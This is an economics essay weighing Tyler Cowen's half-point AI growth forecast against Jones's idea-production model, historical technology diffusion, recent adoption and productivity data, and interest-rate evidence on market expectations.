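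Garett Jones, an economist at Cowen's university, has argued that intelligence matters more to a nation than to the individuals in it. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2015), his theory in *Hive Mind* is that people with higher IQs cooperate better and so build better institutions. He also links IQ to patience. In a German experiment that offered people €100 now or a larger sum in a year, those who scored 15 points higher accepted about €2.50 less for waiting. The effect is small, and comparisons between countries are weak evidence because rich countries can afford the schooling and nutrition that raise test scores. Still, his theory gives a reason why intelligence could have a low return in the labour market but a high return for society.

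Another limitation is that the wage evidence compares brighter workers with less bright ones, whereas Patel asked about additional workers. An extra worker adds roughly their whole wage to output, and the IQ premium is only a small part of that wage.

### The population model Cowen rejects

Patel cited a growth model by Charles Jones, who had spoken at the same conference the day before. He recalled Jones saying that the model's main input was population, and concluded that a tenfold increase in population would produce explosive growth. Cowen didn't accept the model, calling it "far too much a one-factor model".

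Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, starts from the fact that any number of people can use an idea at once. A million workers need a million computers, but somebody has to write a spreadsheet program only once. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, and the number of researchers determines how fast that stock grows. The idea production function, the equation that links research to technology, is

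growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology and R is research effort, measured here by the number of researchers. If the exponent λ (lambda) is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is below 1, the rate less than doubles because researchers partly repeat one another's discoveries. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as technology advances.

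In the long run, technology is proportional to R^(λ/β). Jones puts β at about 3 for the US economy if λ is 1. Ten times the researchers would then eventually make technology 10^(1/3), or about 2.15, times better than it would otherwise have been, and twice the researchers would make it 1.26 times better.

The gain takes decades to arrive. Suppose technology grows 1 percent a year and the number of researchers grows 3 percent a year, which is a steady state when β is 3. The number of researchers then jumps overnight and keeps growing at 3 percent. The equation gives the following path.

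| Years after the jump | Growth in technology, researchers doubled | Technology compared with no jump | Growth in technology, ten times the researchers | Technology compared with no jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 percent a year | the same | 10 percent a year | the same |
| 10 | 1.6 percent | 1.08 times | 3.0 percent | 1.49 times |
| 30 | 1.3 percent | 1.17 times | 1.6 percent | 1.85 times |
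| Eventually | 1.0 percent | 1.26 times | 1.0 percent | 2.15 times |

So Patel was wrong about this use of the model. A one-off tenfold increase in population speeds up progress, but the effect mostly fades within ten years, and even at its peak growth stays below his 20 percent threshold. For technology to keep growing 20 percent a year, the rate needed for output growth of about 30 percent, research effort would have to grow 73 percent a year, since 1.2³ is about 1.73.

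Human populations can't grow like that, but the number of AI researchers might. If firms could use output to create more AI researchers, a larger economy would lead to more research, which would make the economy larger still. The model can then produce explosive growth. Patel's argument works if AI is a population that keeps growing, but not if it is a single large addition.

In Jones's model, doubling the number of researchers leaves technology 17 percent better after 30 years, which is an extra half a percentage point a year. Cowen's forecast of half a point is therefore equivalent to AI doubling the world's research effort once and then adding nothing more. A tenfold increase would add about 2 points a year over the same period. Both figures could be smaller because they don't account for bottlenecks outside research.

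### Does the evidence count against the model?

Cowen told Patel that the world has had large increases in effective population, in terms of purchasing power, but many fields became less innovative until about four years before the interview. He doesn't think the data have validated the model of Paul Romer, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on ideas and growth, and he doesn't agree with Jones's model either.

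Cowen's observation counts against models in which β is zero, such as Romer's original. In those models, a constant number of researchers produces constant growth, and more researchers produce permanently faster growth. But Jones's version allows for what Cowen describes, because research can expand enormously without speeding up growth if each further step takes more effort. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020) found that the effective number of American researchers had risen more than twentyfold since the 1930s, while productivity growth was stable or falling. Jones gets his β of 3 from that record.

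The criticism that the model has only one factor is fair for the very long run, when population growth is the only force left, but less fair for actual history. Jones estimates that population growth accounts for only around 20 percent of American growth since 1950. The rest came from rising education, a better match between people's talents and their jobs, and a larger share of people doing research.

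Cowen would rather emphasise the quality of a society's best people and institutions. His example is Renaissance Florence, a city of around 60,000 people by his estimate, whose art is still valued. Florence shows that a small population can achieve great things, but it is weak evidence that numbers don't matter, because it was picked for its success and many cities of that size left nothing comparable. It also drew on ideas from far outside the city. Jones warns against applying his model to single countries because even Luxembourg and Singapore grow mostly on other people's ideas.

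Jones agrees with Cowen that better researchers can't substitute indefinitely for more researchers. If each year of schooling makes a researcher 5 percent more productive, 20 years makes them about 2.7 times as productive as someone with none. This raises the level of technology only once, because people can't keep adding years of schooling. That limit doesn't obviously apply to AI, because developers can improve it from one version to the next and run as many copies of the best version as their computers allow.

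Jones puts β at about 0.2 for computer chips, so ten times the research effort would eventually make chips 100,000 times better. The gain would be much smaller in the wider economy, which is one reason people who expect a fast takeoff focus on computing and AI research.

### Patel's thought experiments

Patel next asked Cowen to set AI aside and imagine that the world's labour force doubled tomorrow. Cowen said that energy use would probably double over time, but that he wasn't sure the growth rate would change noticeably. Jones's model supports him on the very long-run rate. But total output would roughly double once people had built enough machines and buildings for the newcomers, so it would have to grow much faster than usual until then.

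Patel then reversed the example and asked whether a world of 1 billion people, or 100 million, could sustain today's economy. Cowen said no. He thinks a company or country may implode when it shrinks but doesn't gain in proportion when it grows. That may well be true of sudden changes. Over two centuries, though, the world's population grew from about 1 billion to 8 billion, and average income rose more than tenfold. This doesn't prove that the extra people caused the gain, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that population matters only when it shrinks.

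Patel also described AI as a billion extra people, the smartest and most conscientious available. The world's labour force is about 3.7 billion, so a billion more average workers with average equipment would eventually raise output by about 27 percent. Cowen's half point a year would take nearly 50 years to add as much. If the billion all did research instead, they would join about nine million full-time researchers (UNESCO's figure for 2018) and increase research effort more than a hundredfold. With β at 3, technology would end up almost five times better, and still 2.2 times better if duplication were severe, with λ at 0.5.

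Cowen replied that AIs would be smart and conscientious, but that other inputs, from regulation to energy, would still hold them back. He told Patel to sit down with a committee at a mid-tier state university that is planning how to use AI in the curriculum. He predicted that the committee's report would sound like GPT-4.

Progress studies, the movement whose conference they were attending, holds that reforming institutions such as the National Institutes of Health could raise growth rapidly. Patel asked how that could be true if billions of brilliant workers would make almost no difference. Cowen's reply about diminishing returns is sound here. Suppose the two-task economy from the cost disease argument has an elasticity of 0.5 and a hundred times as much of one task as of the other. Improving the scarce task by 10 percent then raises output by about 10 percent, while ten times as much of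 the abundant task adds less than 1 percent.

But the answer assumes that intelligence is already abundant. If the two tasks start out equal, multiplying either one by ten raises output by 82 percent. Cowen's remarks about the scarcity of talent suggest that the world is closer to this equal starting point than to one where intelligence is abundant.

Cowen's answer to Patel's other charge of contradiction has the same difficulty. Cowen first said that slow sectors hold back growth, then that growth depends on the quality of the best people. Patel asked how restaurants and the best people could both be the bottleneck. Cowen replied that Patel was himself one of the best people and was frustrated by all kinds of things. The two claims can both be true, since talented people may limit the supply of new ideas while slow sectors limit what the economy does with them. But if the best people are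 scarce, AI that could do their work would be extremely valuable. To keep both claims, Cowen has to doubt that AI will match the best people, and later in the interview he said that it "remains to be seen" how much even a pretty strong AI helps with achievement at the very highest levels.

Patel's strongest historical example was China, which grew about 10 percent a year for decades after Deng Xiaoping's reforms, and 15 percent in some years. Cowen answered that China started from an income of around $200 per head and is still a middle-income country, only a little ahead of Mexico. He compared its growth with that of the Industrial Revolution, which was typically about 1.5 percent.

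China's example partly supports both men. Its economy grew 10 percent a year for 30 years, which multiplies output more than seventeenfold, and the country absorbed the changes that came with it, including new cities, power stations and careers for hundreds of millions of people. People can evidently live with change much faster than 2 percent a year. But China was copying technologies that richer countries had already developed and moving workers from farms into factories. A country at the technological frontier has no one to copy, so it could match China's growth only if AI supplied new ideas or the equivalent of those workers. Even China never sustained the 20 percent growth that Patel was asking about.

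### Mowshowitz's critique

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, responded point by point to the first fifteen minutes of the interview. He thought the discussion made sense only if AI improved a good deal but never reached superintelligence. Even in that case, he thought Cowen's growth forecast was too low.

Mowshowitz called Cowen's main error the "Lump of Intelligence fallacy", after the lump of labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work to share out. On this reading, Cowen assumes that intelligence has limited uses, which a large new supply would soon exhaust. But Cowen's argument needs only the weaker assumption that each extra unit of intelligence is worth less than the last, which is normal for any input. Mowshowitz's criticism does apply to Cowen's further step from falling value to a gain of half a point, because Cowen never says how fast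 the value falls.

Mowshowitz also asked why AI wouldn't, in effect, supply more of the best people and get more out of the ones we have. Cowen's answer about bundles of talents meets this objection only if AI can't acquire the missing talents. Mowshowitz accepted that energy supply could become the bottleneck but noted that this implies a lot of growth. The power shortage would come from AI doing an enormous amount of work. This is a good reply to Cowen's forecast, though not to someone who expects growth to stall later.

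He also criticized Cowen's rule of trusting the experts in each field. Cowen thinks that most economists underrate strong AI, yet he cited experts on economic growth to Patel to support his own forecast. If Cowen is right about economists, their growth forecasts are probably too low. Jones is a partial exception, since he has thought about strong AI in detail.

Mowshowitz concluded that Cowen's own estimates imply more growth than Cowen expects. Cowen said that a drug might take 10 years to arrive instead of 20. If AI shortened every such delay by ten years without speeding up discovery, the economy would get each advance a decade early. With growth of 2 percent a year, it would end up 22 percent larger. Spread over 40 years, that adds almost exactly half a percentage point to annual growth, which on this reading matches Cowen's forecast. If AI also doubled the pace of discovery, growth would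 rise to about 4 percent, at least until new ideas became harder to find. Cowen's forecast therefore depends on AI speeding up the delivery of new ideas much more than their production.

Cowen repeated his half-point estimate in February 2025, in an essay that mentions OpenAI's o3 model, and called it "very much a guess". Mowshowitz had supposed that the estimate had risen modestly since the interview, which took place before OpenAI announced o3.

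### Public opposition as a bottleneck

Some of the human bottleneck is deliberate opposition. Cowen told Patel that this opposition would grow once AI started to visibly change the world. He had in mind people who see the benefits but raised their children for a different kind of world. He expected a massive fight, and said he had no prediction about how it would go.

Residents of many American towns have already organised against new data centres, and some local governments have refused permits or temporarily halted construction.

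Cowen was right that people would resist, though often for different reasons than he gave. Opponents usually complain about utility bills, water use and air pollution, as neighbours of a large factory might. Companies can address some of these complaints by paying for their own power or choosing other sites. Objections to AI's effect on work and family life would be much harder for them to address.

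Local refusals are also weak evidence about growth. The United States has about 39,000 counties, cities and towns, and a company that loses in one can build in another, or abroad, though moving takes time and money. To hold AI's contribution down to half a point a year, opposition would have to spread to state and national governments, or to the places where people use AI. Teachers' unions, medical boards and licensing authorities could slow adoption there without blocking any data centres, and companies could not avoid their refusals as easily by moving to another county.

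## How fast technology spreads and what markets expect

Unions and licensing boards can deliberately hold AI back, but Cowen expects it to spread slowly even where nobody objects. He trusts AI researchers about what AI will do, and specialists in diffusion (the spread of a technology through firms, households and institutions) about how long it takes. He told Patel that these specialists never predict a rapid takeoff, so he expects AI to be amazing in the long run and a "tough slog" until then.

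The rule works only if a technology's abilities don't affect how fast it spreads, but they do to some extent. The historical cases all concern machines that couldn't train their own users or connect themselves to a company's old software. Cowen replied that nobody had built a real model to show why diffusion should speed up.

The 2026 survey *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* asked experts how fast the economy would grow if AI progressed rapidly and surpassed people at many mental and physical tasks. They forecast growth of around 4 percent a year. This supports Cowen's view that even strong AI won't cause explosive growth, but 4 percent is two points above the usual baseline, a boost four times as large as the one he forecasts. The survey also found that experts disagree mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it will arrive.

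### Electric motors, printing presses and computers

Cowen thinks electricity may be the best analogy for AI. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share was about a quarter in 1909, just over half in 1919 and nearly four fifths in 1929.

In 1990, the economic historian Paul David explained the delay. In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to every machine. Owners who replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor kept the shaft and saved a little fuel. The large gains came when each machine had its own small motor. Managers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, in single-storey buildings, and stop one without stopping the rest. This usually required a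 new factory, and owners were reluctant to scrap old ones that still worked. In the 1920s, productivity in American manufacturing finally grew about 5 percent a year.

The printing press, Cowen's other example, spread faster but did less for measured income. Johannes Gutenberg was printing in Mainz by about 1450, and by 1500 more than 200 European towns had presses. Book prices fell by about two thirds in that time. The economist Jeremiah Dittmar found in 2011 that towns with early presses grew much faster in the next century than similar towns without them. Yet economists have found almost no effect of the press in estimates of income per person. Most Europeans couldn't read, so few could use printed books at first.

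Computers took more than forty years to raise productivity growth noticeably. The US Census Bureau received one of the first commercial machines in 1951, and in 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age showed up everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Growth in output per hour picked up only from 1995 to 2004, when it was about twice the 2010s rate of 1.5 percent a year, according to Syverson (2026) in *Understanding AI and Productivity*. Much of the revival came from shops that used computers to reorganise their deliveries and stocks, according to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* (February 2026). Jones points out, in remarks quoted by Conversable Economist, that a desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet the US economy still grows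 about 2 percent a year.

These lags are typical. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found in 2010 that countries adopted a new technology an average of 45 years after its invention. But countries adopted newer technologies sooner, and Cowen expects AI to spread faster than electricity did.

Some older technologies also spread quickly. Zvi Griliches's 1957 study of hybrid corn found that Iowa farmers went from planting it on 10 percent of their corn land to 90 percent in about four years. They could grow it in the same fields with the same equipment, and could try a few acres and compare the yields that autumn. Southern states followed years later, largely because seed companies first had to breed varieties for local conditions. A technology that fits into existing work can spread in a few years, while one that needs new buildings or new skills takes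 decades. Much of the dispute over how fast AI will spread is about which kind it will be.

### What half a percentage point amounts to

Cowen didn't explain to Patel how he arrived at his figure of half a point a year. He came closest to doing so in Sana's *AI will change everything, just not all at once*, a 2026 interview with Joel Hellermark. He recalled that better software and inventory management raised US productivity growth by about half a point between 1995 and 1998, which shows that a gain of this size is possible. He said AI is much better than that software, but the bottleneck is people's ability to adopt it rather than its quality, so he thinks the economy is stuck at about half a point again.

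The precedent fits the late 1990s fairly well. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, economists at the Federal Reserve, estimated in 2000 that information technology explained about two thirds of a one-point rise in productivity growth. But the boom continued until 2004. Nine years of productivity growth at 3 percent instead of 1.5 percent would leave output per hour about 14 percent higher. If information technology accounted for two thirds of that, it raised output per hour by roughly 9 percent.

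The 16 to 22 percent that Cowen's half a point of annual growth would add to incomes over 30 to 40 years therefore equals the gain from one or two computer booms, spread over a much longer period. Americans would reach in 30 years the income that would otherwise take about 37, and in 40 years the income that would otherwise take 50.

Measured as income, this gain doesn't fit his phrase about transforming the entire world. Americans' income per person rose by about a fifth between 2015 and 2025, and few people would say the extra income transformed their lives. Cowen argues that growth statistics miss the largest changes. He told Hellermark that if AI produced a cure for pancreatic cancer, the price of the cure would fall from infinity to some finite sum, and no one knows how to turn that into a growth rate. He also thinks that many workers who now finish a four-hour memo in ten minutes take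 the rest of the time as leisure, which the statistics don't count.

Cowen compares the next 30 years to those from 1895 to 1925, when each year felt normal but the world at the end was unrecognisable. The comparison is a good one, because Americans gained cars, aeroplanes, radio and electric light in those years while income per person rose by roughly 70 percent, or 1.8 percent a year, which is about the recent pace. The world can therefore be transformed while growth stays ordinary. But this also makes his half-point growth estimate a poor guide to how much AI will change people's lives, and testing his larger claim that the world will be transformed will require measures such as death rates as well as output.

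Cowen has repeated the estimate throughout 2026. In January he told the technology talk show TBPN that a full point was possible but that he wouldn't count on it. In a keynote on 21 May, as summarised in New Savanna, he called AI "plan A" for avoiding a fiscal crisis. He told Hellermark that growth of 2.5 percent would be enough to fix the US budget deficit. Fortune (2026) reported that the Congressional Budget Office expects AI to add 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth, and that the Penn Wharton Budget Model gives 0.1 to 0.2. Those figures are well under Cowen's, even when multiplied by 1.5 to convert them to output growth.

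When Hellermark asked what would make him raise the forecast to 2 points or more, Cowen said he would do so immediately if he saw inefficient institutions rushing to build AI into their work, which he thinks highly unlikely. His estimate has stayed the same since late 2024, although AI models have improved enormously. This fits his view that model quality isn't the bottleneck, but it also means that only evidence about adoption can count for or against his forecast.

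### Whether a drop-in worker would spread faster

Erdil and Besiroglu answer the comparison with electricity by pointing to the drop-in remote worker. A firm would give such an AI the accounts, instructions and time to learn how the place works that a new employee gets, and wouldn't have to redesign itself. On this view, AI would spread like hybrid seed. Erdil conceded that firms do have to reorganise to get much out of today's tools.

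Coey's related suggestion is to add a third kind of input to Jones and Tonetti's model of weak links: digital labour, which grows as fast as people invest in it. This could ease the main drag on growth in the model, the slow growth of human labour. He thinks AI is already becoming roughly this kind of worker in software engineering.

Employers know how to take on new workers. American firms hire more than 60 million people a year in an economy with about 160 million jobs. If firms added AI workers equivalent to a fifth of those hires each year, the AI workers would equal three quarters of today's workforce within ten years.

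But most of those 60 million fill jobs that other people have just left. Their managers already know what the job is, who checks the work and who is responsible if it goes wrong. Cowen told Hellermark that firms will still need people to accept legal liability, persuade others, deal with politicians and do physical tasks. Firms could have human supervisors handle some of this for AI workers, as they do for junior staff, but supervisors would then become scarce. Cowen also thinks that telling a 40-year-old employee her whole job has changed is about as hard as cutting her pay.

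The reply still weakens Cowen's appeal to history, because past technologies that spread slowly did so for a reason that might not apply to drop-in AI workers. But this matters only once such workers exist, which Erdil expects around 2045. Until then he has to agree that firms must reorganise around imperfect tools, so he and Cowen should expect fairly similar growth for much of the next two decades.

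### Adoption and productivity since 2024

Adoption of current AI tools has been quick but shallow. Surveys by Alex Bick and colleagues, reported by The Economist, found that 41 percent of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, up from 31 percent a year earlier. Only about 13 percent of working-age adults used it every day. The share of all working hours that involved generative AI rose from 4.1 percent in late 2024 to 5.7 percent in mid-2025.

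Firms adopted AI more slowly than their workers did. Late in 2025, 18 percent of American firms used AI, according to Census Bureau figures in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). Weighted by employment, the figure is 32 percent, because large firms adopt first. Ivan Yotzov of the Bank of England and his co-authors found that executives used AI for about an hour and a half a week, and that nine out of ten senior managers saw no measurable gain in labour productivity.

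Reviews of experiments in real workplaces find that AI raises productivity by an average of 15 to 30 percent on the tasks where people use it. The Economist combined these gains with the hours data and estimated that using AI for an additional 1.6 percent of all working hours adds 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points to productivity growth. It called this estimate almost certainly too generous, because the calculation assumes that workers use all the time they save productively.

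Even so, the calculation helps show what Cowen's forecast assumes. If the share of hours rose by 1.6 points every year for 30 years, people would use AI in a little over half of all work. If AI made that work 30 percent more productive, the economy would be about 14 percent more productive than otherwise, close to the 16 percent in Cowen's forecast. This requires AI to keep spreading steadily without getting much more useful where people already use it, which is hard to believe of a technology that now does days of software work unaided.

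*What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (Imas 2026) reviews two studies that suggest gains on single tasks can be much larger than gains for a firm. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard followed 25,000 Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI. In firms that encouraged chatbots and gave training, 93 percent of workers had used them at work, and 19 percent said they saved more than an hour a day. Two years after ChatGPT came out, the effect on earnings and recorded hours was still indistinguishable from zero, and the study ruled out effects above 2 percent. In a separate survey of nearly 750 American finance chiefs, AI raised revenue per worker in 2025 by about 0.8 percent in finance and skilled services and by about 0.4 percent in industries such as construction. The finance chiefs believed the gains were larger and expected them to roughly double in 2026.

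American productivity figures for 2025 started a sharper argument. The Labor Department cut its count of the jobs added that year to 181,000, so the country had produced its output with fewer workers than people had thought. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, estimated productivity growth at about 2.7 percent, roughly double its recent average. He argued that the economy had entered a "harvest phase" (Ma, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, 15 February 2026). The phrase refers to his theory of a productivity J-curve, in which firms that adopt a major technology first spend money on training and reorganisation. The statistics count this spending as a cost rather than an investment, so measured productivity dips, then rises when the spending pays off.

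Five days later the government reported that output had grown at an annual rate of only 1.4 percent in the last quarter, partly because of a government shutdown. The Economist then put productivity growth for the year at about 1.9 percent, slightly below the long-run average. Later official revisions brought the numbers closer to Brynjolfsson's. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist whose analysis Imas summarises, calculated productivity growth of 2.8 percent over one year, 2.5 percent a year over two and 2.2 percent a year over six.

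The revisions help settle how fast productivity grew, but not why. Furman now agrees with Brynjolfsson that AI is contributing, but he also estimated that spending on data centres and similar investment supplied about 90 percent of US growth in the first half of 2025. Researchers at the San Francisco Federal Reserve found almost no underlying productivity gain once they removed the effect of investment. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* offers another explanation for the near doubling of productivity growth, from 1.3 percent a year in 2013–19 to 2.4 percent since 2022. Based on the pattern across industries, it suggests that firms are shedding workers they kept on during the pandemic.

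If AI caused at least half of that 1.1-point rise, Cowen's forecast of half a point has already come true, decades before he expects most institutions to change; if it caused none, his forecast is still open. Either way, these numbers are far below explosive growth. The economy grew at an annual rate of 1.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu. On the day those figures came out, the investor Cathie Wood predicted double-digit growth because businesses and consumers were using 25 times as much AI output as a year earlier. Huxiu's writer replied that GDP measures the value people add, and that large amounts of cheap text can lower prices without adding much value.

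### Five conditions for double-digit growth

In a September 2026 essay, Ben Moll and Alex Imas, two economists who call themselves "extremely bullish" on AI, try to specify what would have to happen for growth to exceed 10 percent. They begin by warning that people find it easier to judge how rich a country will be than how fast it will grow. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows 4.7 percent a year, and one that becomes ten times as rich in 15 years grows 16.6 percent a year. After another 15 years at that rate, it would be a hundred times as rich as at the start.

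They accept that standard growth theory allows such numbers. A slightly extended version of the textbook model they teach to undergraduates produces explosive growth when machines replace labour, because labour no longer limits output. But they think five conditions must all hold for this to happen in reality.

For AI to cause explosive economic growth, automation has to be fast and reach the whole economy. Consumers have to keep spending heavily on machine-made goods instead of shifting their money to things that still need people or scarce materials. Someone has to buy the extra output, and firms have to invest to produce it. AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy too much value. Technology itself has to grow explosively because AI automates research.

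The first condition is Cowen's point about diffusion, and the second is another form of cost disease. The third is new. If automation pushed down wages, many households might be unable to buy what the machines produce, although the owners of the machines could spend more instead. Erdil and Besiroglu would dispute the fifth, because they expect most of the growth to come from automating ordinary work.

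The outcome looks unlikely if it requires all five conditions at once. If each had a 72 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of all five would be about 20 percent. But they are probably not independent, because an AI good enough to automate research would also make fast automation elsewhere more likely. That would make the joint chance higher than the product of the individual chances.

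Moll and Imas, two economists who reject explosive growth, consider growth of 4 to 5 percent a year over the next 10 to 15 years a much more reasonable baseline. Compared with 2 percent growth, that is a boost four to six times as large as Cowen's. After 15 years of 4.5 percent growth, the economy would be about 44 percent larger than with 2 percent growth, while on Cowen's forecast it would be less than 8 percent larger.

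Moll has also bet against explosive growth. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho win if US output per person never rises at least 15 percent above its previous peak within a year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if it does. Using the previous peak means that a rebound from a deep recession doesn't count. The slow-growth side put up $240,000 against $60,000, so betting on explosive growth is profitable on average for anyone who thinks the chance of such a year is above 20 percent. The odds are a weak guide to what MacAskill's side believes, since they might want a higher chance than that before betting because money would matter less to them in a much richer world.

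Anthropic has published a model that explicitly accounts for diffusion. Korinek and colleagues ask how much work AI could affect by 2030, how widely people will use it for that work, and how much it will improve the work. They estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14 percent of work and people used it for a tenth of that, or about 1.4 percent of all work. They then consider three scenarios.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
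|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work AI can affect | 20 percent | 30 percent | 50 percent |
| Share of that work for which people use AI | 20 percent | 40 percent | 60 percent |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4 percent | 12 percent | 30 percent |
| Gain in productivity on that work | 35 percent | 57 percent | more than 100 percent |
| Output compared with no AI | 1.6 percent higher | 8.3 percent higher | 32 percent higher |
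| Growth over the year | 2.4 percent | 5.4 percent | 15.4 percent |
| Unemployment | 3.9 percent | 4.6 percent | 11.9 percent |

Cowen's forecast is close to the modest scenario for 2030, but his 16 percent gain over 30 years is about twice the substantial scenario's gain over four years. His forecast therefore differs from the three scenarios more in how quickly people adopt AI than in whether AI can add that much. In the extreme scenario, AI takes three and a half years to go from being used in 10 percent of the work it can affect to 60 percent. American factories took two decades to go from under 5 percent electric power to just over half.

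The model leaves out robots and limits how much AI can speed up research, which makes its estimates conservative over a longer period. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to any of the scenarios, a qualification that can easily get lost. In October 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told a meeting of the IMF and World Bank that in the company's models the US economy grows from $30 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030, a figure he admitted sounds outlandish. *AI could boost US GDP to $44 trillion by 2030* (2026), in The News International, presents this as a forecast, but it looks like the extreme scenario, in which output in 2030 is 40 percent above its level in mid-2026.

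### Why growth should raise interest rates

Cowen told Patel that real interest rates and stock prices looked "startlingly normal", which he saw as another reason to doubt explosive growth. He argued that investors would have acted if they expected very fast growth, so market prices were consistent with the experts' view.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish had set out the theory behind this argument using data up to the end of 2022. A real interest rate is the rate after inflation. Someone who lends money gives up spending today for more spending later, and the richer they expect to be later, the less they gain from waiting. The standard equation is

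r = ρ + σg

where r is the real interest rate, ρ (rho) is how much people prefer the present, including any risk that they won't live to spend the money, g is the growth rate, and σ (sigma) measures how strongly people dislike large differences between their spending in different years. Chow and colleagues set ρ at 1 percent and σ at 1. Growth of 2 percent a year then gives a real interest rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent.

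A worker earns $50,000 and expects to earn $60,000 next year, a rise of 20 percent. With σ at 1, an extra dollar next year is worth a sixth less to her than a dollar today. She would lend only if she got back $1.20 for each dollar, plus about a cent for waiting. Growth of 20 percent therefore implies a real interest rate of about 21 percent. With σ at 2, the rate would be about 41 percent.

In the data Chow and colleagues use, real interest rates have never been near such levels. The ten-year American real rate ended 2022 at 1.6 percent, and in 2021 the British government sold 50-year bonds with a real rate of minus 2.4 percent. When Cowen spoke in October 2024, almost two years after the release of ChatGPT, the ten-year American rate was still a little under 2 percent. Chow and colleagues concluded that either advanced AI is decades away or markets are badly wrong about it. If markets are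 wrong, investors could make a fortune by betting that rates will rise.

Across four countries, higher real interest rates tended to be followed by higher growth over the next 10 to 20 years, but the evidence is limited. Inflation-protected bonds have existed for only a few decades, so the observations overlap heavily, and Chow and colleagues warn against taking the statistical relationship too literally.

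A more serious problem is that the test can't detect a moderate probability of explosive growth. Lenders value repayment most in futures where they are poor, and explosive growth would make them rich, so futures with explosive growth have little weight in the price of a bond. The following table applies the same equation to investors who think there is some chance of 20 percent growth for the next ten years and otherwise expect 2 percent.

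| Chance of ten years of 20 percent growth | Ten-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0 percent |
| 10 percent | 3.9 percent |
| 20 percent | 4.8 percent |
| 50 percent | 8.4 percent |
| Certain | 21.2 percent |

A 10 percent chance adds less than one point to interest rates. Nobody could detect that from the level of rates, because the equation's error is already larger. It predicts 3 percent with no AI, when the actual rate was below 2. A 20 percent chance of a single year of 15 percent growth, the odds in Moll's bet, would add only about a quarter of a point. If investors gave even odds to a decade of 20 percent growth starting in 2045, the 30-year rate would be about 1.7 points higher, a difference that heavy government borrowing or a change in central bank policy could hide.

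So calm markets are good evidence against people who are confident that explosive growth will begin within a few years, but much weaker evidence against someone who gives it a 10 percent chance, or who expects it in twenty years as Erdil does.

In a newspaper column, Cowen predicted that a true AI boom would raise real interest rates for several decades, mainly because firms would borrow to build chip factories, power stations and data centres. He said human-level AI could raise investment by 5 percent of US output or more. This adds to the saving argument for high rates in a boom, so their absence is stronger evidence that markets don't expect one. But in a February 2026 poll of economists by the University of Chicago's Clark Center, cited in Robeco's *Divergent*, nearly 60 percent said AI would have a negligible effect on the neutral real interest rate, the rate that neither speeds up nor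 slows down the economy.

### Objections to the test, and studies of bond yields

One objection to the interest-rate test is that only a few people might get rich, so everyone else would have no reason to save less. Chow and colleagues reply that wealthy investors have the most influence on prices, so their expectations would still raise rates. Nicholas Decker's objection in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) is harder to answer. He points out that growth can mean better goods as well as more of them. If AI leads to medicines that money can't buy today, a dollar in the future could be worth more than a dollar now. People would then save more, and rates might fall just before the boom.

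In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), economists Andrews and Farboodi studied how bond yields move when AI companies release new models. The latest version, from July 2026, covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell around these dates, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI to arrive sooner.

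This is the opposite of what the simple theory predicts if good AI news means faster growth. Taken literally, the drop would mean that each release led investors to expect consumption to grow about 0.05 percentage points a year more slowly, or to see extreme outcomes such as human extinction or unlimited abundance as less likely. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), a post about the paper's first version on Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, answered its title's question with "No". Andrews and Farboodi now lean toward yes, arguing that investors must be taking the possibility of transformative AI seriously because new models move the prices of bonds that have no direct connection with AI.

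Later studies give reasons why yields could fall even if investors expect faster growth. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, notes that AI shifts income towards the owners of capital, who save more of it, and extra saving lowers interest rates. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, co-written by Howard Kung and James Paron, argues that faster growth makes government debt safer because tax revenue rises with the economy while most spending doesn't. It estimates that an extra half a point of growth, the same figure Cowen uses, would raise the value of US debt by $6.5 trillion, and that debt would settle near 124 percent of GDP in 2055 instead of reaching 172 percent. This supports Cowen's claim that half a point would help the budget a great deal, although debt would still be higher than today's 100 percent.

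These explanations are plausible for small changes in growth, but they don't explain how real rates could stay near 2 percent if investors were confident of 20 percent growth, since a bond that is already very safe can't become much safer.

The pattern may also be less firm than it looks. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields typically rose by about a tenth of a percentage point around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Adding these releases to the sample made the cumulative effect hard to distinguish from zero. So these studies suggest that AI news moves the bond market, but not that investors have settled on faster or slower growth.

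### What share prices add

Share prices have looked much less normal than bond yields since Cowen's interview. According to Robeco, by February 2026 investors had gone from worrying that AI was overhyped to worrying that it would replace whole lines of business. Shares in financial services, freight logistics and commercial property brokers fell sharply within weeks.

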